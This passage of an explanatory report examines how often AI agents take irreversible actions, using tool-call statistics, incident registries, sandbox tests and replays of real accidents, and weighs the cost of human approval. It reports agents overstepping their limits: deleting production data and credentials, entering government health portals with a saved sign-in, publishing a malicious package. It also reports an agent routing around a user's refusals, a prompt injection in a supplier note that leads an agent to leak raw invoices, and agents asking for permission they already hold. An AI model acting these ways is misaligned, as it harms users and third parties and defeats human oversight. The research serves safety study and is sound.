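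Small labelling errors also make a large difference when the share is this low. If only 0.4 per cent of calls were truly irreversible and Claude mislabelled 0.4 per cent of the rest as irreversible, the measured share would still be about 0.8 per cent. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but the article gives no error rate for the irreversibility label.

Anthropic's figure is lower than the share in Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry, which classes about a fifth of the tools it lists as irreversible. The two are compatible because the registry counts each tool once, while Anthropic counted each use. A coding agent may read and edit files hundreds of times before it publishes anything.

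Counting by call also gives long coding runs more weight than short tasks. Suppose one agent makes 200 calls to fix a bug, and another makes four to handle a refund, the last of which sends the money. One call in 204 is irreversible, or about 0.5 per cent, but half the tasks end with an irreversible action. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample. The share of irreversible calls could therefore rise as agents take on more sales, finance and customer service work, even if no agent becomes less careful.

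The sample is also limited to one provider's models over a few months in late 2025 and early 2026. It mixes real use with tests, and several of the riskiest groups of calls appeared to be security evaluations.

The 0.8 per cent is an estimate of how often agents took irreversible actions, whether or not those actions were mistakes. Most emails that agents send to customers, for example, presumably contain what the company wanted to say. Calculating an accident rate would also require knowing how many of the irreversible actions were wrong.

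### From one call to a whole task

Even if only 0.8 per cent of calls are irreversible, a task can be much more likely to include one, because agents often make many calls per task. If each call independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible call in a run of 100 would be 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55 per cent. The chance would be about 8 per cent for a run of ten calls and about 98 per cent for a run of 500.

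Real calls aren't independent, because they depend on the agent's job and tools. Imagine 1,000 runs of 100 calls each, with 800 irreversible calls among them. If those calls are spread randomly across the runs, about 550 runs contain at least one. If they all come from agents that send 20 customer emails per run, only 40 runs do. If each affected run instead ends in a single irreversible step, such as submitting a form after a long search, 800 runs contain one.

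With this average, the share of runs that include an irreversible call could be anywhere from 0.8 to 80 per cent. At the low end, eight runs would consist entirely of irreversible calls and the other 992 would have none. The 55 per cent figure is therefore a good reason not to dismiss a small share per call, but it's a poor estimate of how many tasks include an irreversible step. Anthropic can't narrow the range with this sample because it can't reliably link separate API requests into one session.

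Mistakes are even less independent of one another than the calls are. An agent that has confused production with staging is likely to repeat the mistake in every later command, so one wrong belief can cause a dozen irreversible calls in a single run while thousands of other runs have none.

### How often a person was involved

The 73 per cent figure is probably too high. Anthropic checked a sample by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no person involved, but sometimes wrong when it classified a call as having one. For example, it could make this mistake when a conversation contains a user's message only because an agent is moderating that message. At least about a quarter of the calls therefore seem to have had no person involved, unless a customer had a reviewer whom Anthropic couldn't see.

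A person involved "in some way" may not have approved the call. The article doesn't report how many irreversible calls had a person involved, and these calls are so rare that it could be all or none of them. Claude found a person involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on the most complex ones.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in its own product, Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users turned off all approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening.

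That is a sensible way to supervise a long edit, because a user who stops it halfway can usually discard the result. It works less well for an irreversible action, which may finish before anyone can react, as the deletion at PocketOS did.

### Why reported accidents don't give a failure rate

Catalogues of accidents start from the harm rather than the calls. For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of sources, from security advisories to court records, for events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records.

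| How the event came to light | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in ordinary use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability report or research demonstration | 285 | 5 |

In 336 of the 487 records, a generative system itself took the action. Realized harm followed in 81 of these, or 24 per cent. This share depends heavily on who publishes what, so it doesn't measure how often agents' runs, or even their failures, cause harm. One security blog, Embrace The Red, was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realized harm. Without that blog the share would be 31 per cent, and without the ten largest publishers it would be 40 per cent.

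Harm occurred in 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker, or 95 per cent, a far higher share than in the cases with one. This is probably because people seldom report near misses. An agent that deletes a database may make the news, but one that almost does so is unlikely to. If hardly anyone reported near misses, the share would be close to 100 per cent however careful agents were.

Public reports don't include how often agents did similar work without incident, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Fifty reported deletions could have come from 50,000 runs or from five billion. The count of failures is also incomplete, because many companies presumably repair the damage and tell nobody. The 547 incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas collected from users of coding assistants have the same gap.

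Counting reports year by year doesn't solve the problem, because reports would increase with use even if agents made fewer mistakes. Separate research by Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Aviation has long had the same difficulty. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA, which runs a voluntary system for reporting flight safety problems, warns that the reports can't establish how common those problems are.

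Among the registry's 336 records, realized harm appears in 8 per cent of those about assistants that act only with approval and in 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous systems. Approval may well prevent harm, but these figures can't establish that, because the approval group consists almost entirely of vulnerability reports and demonstrations. It has only two records of attacks or failures in use, compared with 33 in the fully autonomous group.

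A larger count comes from Cyera, a company that sells data security products. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) analyzed 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 cases in which agents had damaged a business. Of these, 188 involved no outside attacker, more than twice the registry's 87 over a shorter period.

The two teams may have defined an incident differently, though a security company also has a commercial reason to define it broadly. The 188 cases are best treated as one vendor's count. Dividing them by 7,246 would not give a failure rate, because all 7,246 items were already reports of something going wrong.

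Catalogues are much better at showing what kinds of harm happen than how often. Of the registry's 184 cases of realized harm, 87 had no attacker. Yet an attacker causes the problem in all 1,054 tests in InjecAgent, a widely used safety test set. An agent could pass all of them and still delete the wrong folder when its owner asks it to tidy up.

### Tests of unrequested damage

Several researchers have since tested agents on ordinary requests. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put coding agents in sandboxes containing something the agents had no permission to touch. In one test, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth holds the only copy of the production system's credentials. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four agents deleted the credentials.

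The researchers call an action overeager if the request did not authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changed something or read from a place they had marked as sensitive. They did about 7,500 runs of 500 scenarios, using four coding agents and six language models. A program judged each run from logs and copies of the files taken before and after. The table gives the share of runs with at least one overeager action for the three models tested in all four agents.

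| Coding agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7 per cent | 11.8 per cent | 12.8 per cent |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4 per cent | 10.0 per cent | 13.1 per cent |
| Codex CLI | 5.4 per cent | 6.6 per cent | 13.5 per cent |
| OpenHands | 1.1 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 4.5 per cent |

The rate of overstepping varied with the software running the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 per cent of runs inside Claude Code but in about 1 per cent inside OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues. However, they ran the agents with the permission gate disabled. A user who reads Claude Code's approval prompts might have stopped many of these actions, so the 27.7 per cent rate applies more to users who switch the prompts off.

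The scenarios also aren't a sample of ordinary work, because the researchers kept only those in which a scripted careless agent fell into more traps than a scripted careful one. Every task therefore offered a chance to overstep, and most real tasks probably don't offer such a tempting one.

A person reviewed 50 runs and found that the program had missed no overeager ones, but about a quarter of those it flagged were harmless. All these false alarms came from one category, files that change between a check and their use. That category was among the most frequently flagged in most of the combinations, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

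Telling an agent its limits can help a lot. Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code 76 scenarios with and without a paragraph stating what the user allowed. Removing the paragraph raised the overeager rate from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent with Sonnet 4.6, and from zero to 17.1 per cent with GLM-4.6. But in the larger set, where the scenarios also differed in other ways, the effect with GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. MiniMax's rate without the paragraph was 21.1 per cent on one version of the 76 scenarios and 6.6 per cent on another. A clear statement of limits is worth writing, but it can't be relied on to remove most of the risk.

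### A search for weak spots

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found higher rates, partly because its method is designed to find failures. It combined 24 kinds of overstepping with five ways of expressing whether the user had given permission, such as silence or an explicit refusal, for a total of 120 combinations. After each batch of runs, software updated its estimate of how often each combination made the agent overstep and gave most of the remaining runs to the combinations that did so most often. Each kind of overstepping still got between 15 and 30 of the 500 runs. The software also added one or two nudges to every scenario, either in the prompt or in the files.

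Across 10,000 runs with four coding agents and five models, 19.51 per cent included an overeager action. The rate ranged from 4.8 per cent for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2 per cent for OpenHands with GLM-5. These figures can help developers find an agent's weaknesses before customers do. They are not estimates of how often agents overstep in normal use, because the testing software kept returning to cases where something had already gone wrong.

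OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first paper and the highest single rate in *SNARE*. The two papers tested partly different models, and the nudges may have affected agents unequally. The oracle (the program that judges each run) also counts any file that an agent adds or deletes without being asked, so it could penalise an agent for leaving behind a harmless helper script. Both papers found that the choice of coding agent mattered more than the choice of model, but they can't both be used to decide which coding agent is safest.

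Neither paper measured whether anyone could undo the damage. In one scenario, a user asks for a script to move data to a new database, and the agent copies the live database password into the script. Deleting the line is enough if nobody else has opened the file, but not if the developer has already published it. The test counts either case as one overeager run. Kaya and colleagues did check whether losses were permanent in their database trials, but only with small models.

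### Replaying real accidents

Wang and colleagues' system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds a reported accident offline and creates a matched control that lacks only the hazard blamed in the report. It runs the same models in both, and the difference in harm rates is an estimate of how much harm the hazard causes.

In the scenario based on the SaaStr deletion, the agent has to fix a bug during a code freeze, and running the software tests is a natural part of that task. The hazard is that these tests use the production database. In the control, they use a temporary one. Models deleted the production rows in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

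The researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran them with five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The reported harm occurred at least once in 89 per cent of the replications. Depending on the model, agents repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions, compared with at most 1 per cent in the controls. Some replications involved an attacker who planted instructions for the agent to find, but those without an attacker caused more harm with every model.

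When agents built on other models face a situation similar to one in a reported accident, they often do the same thing. This is the strongest evidence so far that many of those accidents weren't freak events. Adding a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm, to 2 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while an equally long note on an unrelated subject left most of it in place. This suggests that the agents had often failed to notice the danger and would have avoided it if they had noticed it.

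Language models also did most of the work of building the replications, which could have introduced errors. Wang and colleagues had a model from a different company review each build, and they used ordinary code to decide whether harm had occurred. In a test, the checks rejected all eight faulty builds but also 11 of 18 sound ones. When the team had some incidents rebuilt blind, agents caused harm in 11 of 30 sessions, close to the 11 of 33 in the original builds.

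Each incident has only a small number of sessions, so if a model causes no harm in 15 sessions, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 20 per cent. The paper calls its models current, but at least one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, already had a successor, which the researchers used to build replications. A newer model might do better, and vendors can rerun the incidents to find out.

The rates also apply only once an agent has encountered the hazard. A company whose tests never touch the production database can't have this form of the SaaStr accident, whichever model it uses.

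### Accidents during tests

Tests have caused some of the incidents. In 2026 several laboratories disclosed that agents they were testing had acted on outside organisations' systems. Examples include the malicious package that one of Anthropic's models published and the false-identity campaign that an agent ran during AISI's tests.

Wang and colleagues report that the Australian government opened an investigation in September 2026 after one of OpenAI's agents accessed government health portals, including Medicare statistics. In their replication of the incident, models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter a restricted part of the portal in 14 of 15 sessions, but in none of the 30 control sessions.

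These disclosures weaken the argument that only careless customers have such accidents, because the laboratories employ specialists who expect agents to misbehave, and their agents still reached real systems. But the disclosures mostly describe individual events, without the number of tests that had none. AISI did report how many runs it had made, but its permissive setup makes the result a poor guide to ordinary use.

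A laboratory that searches its logs thoroughly and publishes what it finds will also look worse than one that does neither. Comparing laboratories by number of disclosures could therefore reward the less open ones.

### Why the figures seem to disagree

Taken alone, the tool-call study suggests that irreversible actions are rare and usually supervised. In the controlled tests, agents overstepped or caused harm in up to a third of runs with many of the models, and sometimes more. Both findings can be true because the study covers ordinary calls, while the tests use situations chosen for their dangers.

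The number of irreversible accidents depends on how many tasks agents carry out, how many of those tasks contain a hazard the agent could trigger, how often the agent triggers it, and how often the damage can't be repaired. Suppose agents at a large company carry out 10,000 tasks a day and one in 1,000 contains a hazard. If agents trigger a quarter of those hazards, the company has 2.5 accidents a day. If one accident in five can't be repaired, the company has one irreversible accident every two days. If one task in 100 contained a hazard, it would have five irreversible accidents a day.

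Controlled tests have measured only how often agents fall into a hazard, the quarter in this example. That rate varies widely with the coding agent, the model and the wording of the request. The tool-call study roughly estimates how often agents do things that would be hard to repair, but not how often a hazard was present. Catalogues confirm that all the steps sometimes occur together and harm real people.

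The share of tasks that contain a hazard is the largest unknown. It might be almost zero at a company that keeps production credentials away from its agents, while another company's agents might come across such credentials every day. An average across all companies would be of limited use to either.

A company could estimate what share of its agents' actions are irreversible by sampling complete tasks and checking which systems the agent could have changed, whether it chose the right one, and whether a usable copy existed. Hosting companies could also count how many customers ask them to restore something an agent deleted, if they recorded which requests came from agents. Anthropic recommends that developers monitor agents after release, and linking a customer's calls into whole sessions would be a good first step.

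## How much of agents' usefulness depends on irreversible actions

An agent can compare products, write a reply or repair a program without doing anything that is hard to undo. If a person has to make the final payment, send the message or deploy the program, the agent's usefulness depends on how much work that leaves them. For most of the work people now give agents, it seems to leave fairly little. It leaves a lot more in customer service, and in tasks so small or urgent that asking someone defeats the purpose of using an agent.

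### The withholding test

One way to measure this is to take away one kind of action, leave the agent all its other tools, and see which tasks it can still finish. If it can't finish a task, a person does the rest and the tester records how long that takes.

Suppose a shop employee needs six minutes to handle a refund request alone. An agent that isn't allowed to send money can still find the order, check that the goods came back, read the refund policy and prepare the payment. If the employee then needs 30 seconds to check and release it, the employee still saves five and a half minutes.

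If a person needs *m* minutes to do a whole task and *a* minutes to finish it after the agent, withholding the action loses *a*/*m* of the time that a fully independent agent would save. That is about 8 per cent for the refund. For a one-line email telling a customer that the shop closes at six, it is close to 100 per cent, because checking the email takes about as long as writing it.

The fraction doesn't count time spent waiting. A refund request that arrives at 22:00 may need only 30 seconds of the employee's time, but won't get it until 9:00. The fraction also doesn't count the mistakes that the employee catches, which are the reason for withholding the action from the agent.

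The final action is the main point of some tasks, such as paying a bill, sending a reminder or booking a table. In other tasks, the user mainly wants what the agent produces, such as a draft contract or code for review, and may prefer to take the last step personally. An agent that can't take the final action is still almost as useful for drafting a contract, but it leaves a bill unpaid unless someone is available to complete the payment, which may take only one click.

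Nobody appears to have run this test on a broad sample of real work, and the usual benchmarks can't replace it because they give credit only for finished tasks. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites an observation that graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card. An agent that prepared a refund perfectly and waited for approval would also fail.

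*READY or Not* (2026) describes a method that comes closer. A company runs an agent on typical cases from its workflow, looks for the cheapest form of human oversight that meets its limits on reliability and risk, and tests that choice on cases it had held back. The company could use the same method to estimate the cost of withholding each action from the agent.

### The reversibility ratio

Zhai and colleagues' reversibility ratio is the share of available tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse. It looks like a shortcut because it requires only a list of the agent's tools. Below are the ratios for two small examples.

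| | Refund request | Code repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that change nothing | Look up the order, read the refund policy, track the returned parcel | Read files, search the code, run tests on a copy |
| Tools with an exact inverse | Save a draft reply | Edit a file |
| Other tools | Send the refund | Deploy the fix to customers |
| Reversibility ratio | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

The ratios are equal, but an agent that can't deploy its work still delivers a tested repair, which many teams would have a colleague review anyway, whereas a customer doesn't get their money back if the agent can't issue refunds.

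The ratio doesn't capture this because it counts every tool equally, regardless of how much each contributes. If the shop gave its agent five more ways to look things up, the ratio would rise to 0.9, but the refund would matter as much as before. Counting calls instead of tools has the same problem. If an agent made 49 harmless calls and then sent the refund the customer had asked for, 98 per cent of its calls would be harmless.

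Zhai and colleagues designed the ratio to predict how hard it is to change one's mind during a task, not to measure value. One of their test tasks is planning an event in 15 steps. In the first eight, the agent searches for venues and caterers and drafts a plan, a budget and a guest list. In the other seven, it sends a proposal, books the venue, orders the food, sends invitations and a reminder, and makes two payments. An agent limited to the first eight steps would leave the user to do the other seven, but it may well have done most of the work by finding the venue and working out the budget.

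Their experiments come close to a withholding test, because they switched off some or all of the tools that have no exact inverse. Agents that knew the user's final wishes from the start scored 3.89 out of 5 on average with only reversible tools, and 3.36 when three-quarters of the tools had no exact inverse. The missing tools could still have been useful, because an automatic judge looked for conflicts between the user's wishes and what the agent had done, and an agent without a booking tool can't create a conflict by booking the wrong venue.

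### A replay of 1,209 runs

The best available evidence on how much agents' usefulness depends on irreversible actions comes from Waghmare and Sufi. They used recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, working on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and tau-squared-bench. In 1,209 of these runs, nobody was attacking the agent. Waghmare and Sufi went through the recorded calls, without running the agent again, and counted the approval points, which are the calls at which a given policy would have required a person's approval.

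Their main policy let the agent make R0 and R1 calls, which change nothing or make changes that can be exactly undone, but required it to ask before any other call. Once the agent had read data, it also had to ask before any call that could send information out, unless the destination was on an approved list, which they left empty.

The 1,209 runs contained 8,761 calls, of which 1,904 (22 per cent, or about 1.6 per run) were approval points. The agent had originally succeeded in 770 runs. The policy would have stopped it at least once in 651 of those, and the other 119 (15.5 per cent) had no approval points.

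The result depends on which calls the policy requires approval for. Under a narrower policy that required approval only for high-severity calls, the number of approval points fell to 1,087, and 312 of the successful runs (40.5 per cent) had none.

It also depends on the kind of work, as the counts for the main policy show.

| Benchmark setting | Runs | Approval points | Per run |
|---|---|---|---|
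| Retail customer service | 456 | 776 | 1.7 |
| Telecom customer service | 456 | 711 | 1.6 |
| Airline customer service | 200 | 332 | 1.7 |
| Office work | 40 | 24 | 0.6 |
| Slack | 21 | 47 | 2.2 |
| Travel planning | 20 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Banking | 16 | 8 | 0.5 |

Customer service tasks make up 92 per cent of the runs, so the overall figures mostly reflect them. The customers in these tasks usually want something changed, such as an order or a flight. Agents reached an approval point much less often in the office and travel tasks, though those samples are small. None of the runs involve coding.

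The 15.5 per cent does not measure how much usefulness would remain if a company withheld these actions. In practice, a person would approve most of the requests and the agent would carry on. Nobody approved or refused anything in the replay, which counted later calls even where a refusal might have ended the run.

Not all of the other 651 successful runs needed an irreversible action, because the policy also stops R2 and R3 calls, which someone can compensate for or reverse with effort. For example, a customer can place a cancelled order again. This is one reason approval points are much more common here than the 0.8 per cent of calls that Anthropic classed as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi also classified the benchmarks' 106 tools using their own judgement, and a newer model might approach the same tasks differently.

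Even so, the replay suggests that customer service agents can seldom complete a request without making a tool call that somebody might want to check. They make fewer than two such calls per request on average, so checking them is much less work than handling the request.

### What people use agents for

Coding is by far the largest use of agents in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, and it depends little on irreversible actions because it mainly produces files that a person can inspect and discard.

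For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic used a model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 by their main purpose. Of these, 56 per cent were for writing, fixing or testing code, 14 per cent for planning a change or understanding an existing system, and 13 per cent for analysing data or writing documents. An agent can do nearly all of this work and leave the last step to its user.

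The remaining 17 per cent were for operating software, which includes deploying it, configuring it and monitoring systems. Agents would lose the most usefulness here if they couldn't take irreversible actions, and this share rose from 14 to 21 per cent over the seven months. The study leaves out sessions in which nobody was interacting with the agent, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. Unattended agents presumably take the final step themselves more often, so the 83 per cent figure may understate how much agents depend on irreversible actions.

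Companies had already found uses for agents that stop and hand their work to a person. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, including 86 whose systems were in production or a pilot. Among the deployed systems, 68 per cent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Interviewees said that even agents for outside customers typically assisted an expert, who made the final check. One agent, for example, prepares clinicians' requests for insurance approval.

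This is good evidence that agents can be worth having without being able to finish the job, since 80 per cent of the respondents with deployed systems gave higher productivity as a reason for building them. It's weaker evidence that more freedom would add little to agents' usefulness. According to Pan and colleagues, teams deliberately gave up some capability to keep control, because reliability was their biggest problem. The answers date from 2025, and a team with a more reliable model might now choose differently. Many of the respondents probably came from the researchers' own professional networks.

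Experienced Claude Code users tend to turn off approvals, evidently because they find it tedious to approve each action. This doesn't show that they want the agent to do anything irreversible, since most of what it does without approval is presumably file edits and test runs. Some users may just be changing a default that never suited them, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff also fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models could explain both changes. The company concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells the product that such rules would slow down, but the available measurements of approval mostly support its conclusion.

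### What an approval costs

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers decided whether to approve actions proposed by an agent. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions. In half of these, the action broke a rule the user had set.

| What the prompt showed | Median time | Rule-breaking requests approved | Legitimate requests refused |
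|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 16.3 seconds | 55.0 per cent | 8.3 per cent |
| The exact details of the call as well | 23.4 seconds | 43.3 per cent | 10.0 per cent |
| The user's rules and a full log as well | 38.6 seconds | 32.5 per cent | 12.5 per cent |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 33.2 seconds | 24.2 per cent | 14.2 per cent |

One scenario shows why the short description did so badly. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a person who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

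Reviewing the 1,904 approval points in the replay at 33 seconds each would take about 17 and a half hours, or 52 seconds per run. Using the short description would halve that time, but people who read it approved more than half of the requests they should have refused. Faster approvals may therefore save time mostly by giving up the protection they are meant to provide.

Wrongly refused requests also make agents less useful. If a reviewer refuses 14 per cent of legitimate requests, a task with two approval points has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one wrong refusal, assuming the two decisions are independent.

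These numbers are rough. The volunteers were unpaid and judging made-up work, and seeing a bad request every other time may have made them more suspicious than an office worker would be. The fourth prompt appeared to work better than the third, but Hossain and colleagues can't rule out that the two work equally well.

The time spent on approvals also adds up. In a typical Claude Code session, the user writes about four prompts, and each leads to around ten actions. If every action needed a 16-second approval, the user would spend about 11 minutes per session on approvals, mostly for actions that are easy to undo. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had given up reviewing permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue and too much information.

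*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Prompts about harmless actions can therefore make irreversible actions less safe, because people stop reading the prompts or switch them off.

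An agent that asks for approval may also wait a long time for an answer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) covers tests of five harnesses, the programs that run a model and its tools, and four of them wait for approval with no time limit. If the agent asks for approval just after its user has gone home, a job that needed ten more minutes may not finish until the next morning.

How a company imposes the rule can matter more than the rule itself. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on simulated personnel and server tasks. In 24 of the 144 scenarios, the user had explicitly authorised the action, so the agent should have acted. When the researchers only told the models to be careful, GPT-4o acted in one of these 24 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 in two and Llama 3.1 8B in 20. When a separate program checked each call instead, each of the seven models acted in 18 to 22 of them,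 and the action was blocked in 87.5 to 91 per cent of the hazardous scenarios.

With only 24 authorised scenarios, small differences between the models mean little, but a drop to one or two is too large to ignore. A company that tried only the written instruction might conclude that its agent is useless unless it can act freely, when the problem is that the agent keeps asking for permission it already has.

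### Drafts, staged changes and delays

A company can often keep most of an agent's value by changing when the irreversible step happens or how many steps a person has to review.

An agent can draft an email for a person to send. Drafting works best when reading takes much less time than writing, as with a long report. With a staged change, the agent works on a separate copy, and a person accepts the finished result. A developer can review one pull request instead of approving the 60 edits that went into it, and can run tests on it first. For databases, the agent can try its commands on a recent copy and show which rows would change.

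Delayed execution keeps even more of the value, because the action goes ahead unless someone objects. If a newsletter is scheduled for the next morning and its editor is happy with it, the editor doesn't have to do anything. The drawback, as with Railway's 48-hour window, is that people may not object simply because they haven't looked.

A user can also approve a whole plan at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the coding agent Devin as an example. For the event in Zhai and colleagues' task, the user could approve a venue, a guest list and a maximum price once, instead of answering seven requests. But plan approval wouldn't catch the altered file in the auditor example, because sending a file to the auditor was part of the plan.

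Software can take over some of that checking. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file, and it detected 89.2 per cent of 120 rule-breaking requests. When they let it block one agent's actions, the share of harmful actions that went through fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent, and the agent completed only slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

For small payments, a budget may be enough without a person checking each one. Suppose a shop handles 100 refunds a day, 80 of them under £20. An employee who spends 33 seconds checking each refund needs 55 minutes for all of them. If the agent may send the small ones itself, the employee needs only 11 minutes for the rest. The shop could lose at most £1,600 a day on 80 small refunds. It also needs a limit on the daily total, because an agent that makes a mistake may send far more than 80.

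Simulations by Zhai and colleagues support their advice to leave irreversible steps until late in a task. If a user changed their mind before the agent had taken any step that could not be exactly undone, the change did little harm under any strategy. Once the agent had taken all such steps, even starting over did not fully repair the harm.

None of these substitutes works if the agent can reach the same result another way. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by a different route, and the person could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. An agent that is only allowed to draft emails should therefore have no credentials that let it send them through a script.

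### When speed is the service

Most deployed agents don't need to respond quickly. Among the systems in Pan and colleagues' survey, 66 per cent could take minutes or longer, including 17 per cent with no set limit. Of the 20 they studied in detail, 15 could work in the background, and some handled requests in hourly or overnight batches. An approval that takes half a minute should fit into most such schedules if someone is on duty to give it.

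The other five needed to respond in real time, and some of these were voice agents. A voice agent can't leave a draft for review, because the caller hears each sentence as the agent produces it. Even a 16-second review of each answer would make the conversation impossible. The company can limit the information the agent has and have it pass difficult calls to a person, but it can't run a voice agent without letting it send messages.

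Waiting can also destroy the value of a purchase or a trade. Someone who asks an agent to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale, or running shoes if the price drops overnight, wants it to act when they can't. In these cases, a limit agreed in advance is a better safeguard than a confirmation prompt that the user won't see in time.

Urgent actions are often reversible, though. If an agent notices at 3 a.m. that someone has broken into an account, it can suspend the account and leave the decision to delete it until the morning. If a new version of a website is failing, the agent can restore the old one. A company can let an agent take these actions without also letting it destroy anything, which weakens the argument that agents need irreversible actions to respond quickly.

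### A verdict for each kind of action

No study has measured dependence separately for each kind of action. The table gives judgements, and its last column notes where data support them.

| Kind of action | Dependence | What would be hard to replace | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | Low | Erasing data by a legal deadline, or freeing a full disk at once | Judgement |
| Ordinary purchases | Low to moderate | Buying while the user is asleep or busy | Judgement |
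| Tiny payments between programs, fast trading | High | Nearly everything | Judgement |
| Public posts and sensitive messages | Low | Little, apart from urgent announcements | Judgement |
| Live conversations and routine replies | High | Immediate answers | Survey data for voice agents, otherwise judgement |
| Changes to code | Low | Little, while the change awaits review | Usage data |
| Operating live software | Moderate | Repairs when no engineer is available | Judgement |
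| Customers' accounts and bookings | High, though others can often reverse or compensate for the change | Finishing a request in one conversation | Replay of benchmark runs |
| Physical equipment | High in a robotic laboratory, otherwise uncertain | Experiments that use up material | Judgement |

Deletion is the easiest irreversible action for agents to do without. An agent can tidy a folder just as well by moving the unwanted files somewhere else, and a scheduled program can delete them a month later. Companies still need to delete some data to limit storage costs or because they must erase a customer's records, but a person can approve those deletions in batches.

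An agent's usefulness depends more on being able to make some payments than others. Choosing a laptop may take an evening and paying for it a minute, so a shopping agent that stops at the checkout has done most of the work. But when an agent pays another program one cent, the time a person would spend approving the payment is worth more than the purchase. Such payments need a spending limit instead of individual approval. Agents still make so few of them that blocking them today would do the economy very little harm.

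Customer service is the hardest case. The replay suggests that most successful requests involve a change to an account or an order, and customers who want to move a flight won't be satisfied with a draft. A person can approve the change in under a minute, but that person has to be available whenever customers are. For a small firm, this may remove the main reason for having an agent, which was to help people at night. The firm could let the agent make changes that are reversible the next day at a known cost, and hold the rest until morning.

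An agent's usefulness with physical equipment can depend heavily on irreversible actions that pose little danger. GPT-5's experiments at Ginkgo's laboratory used up their ingredients, so in a strict sense each was irreversible, and without them the project would have produced only untested recipes. Asking a person about each of the nearly 30,000 mixtures would have been impractical. Asking about each of the 480 plates, at 33 seconds per plate, would have taken about four and a half hours spread over six months. That might have been feasible, but a reviewer with half a minute to look at 384 wells would probably have missed the error in the unit conversion.
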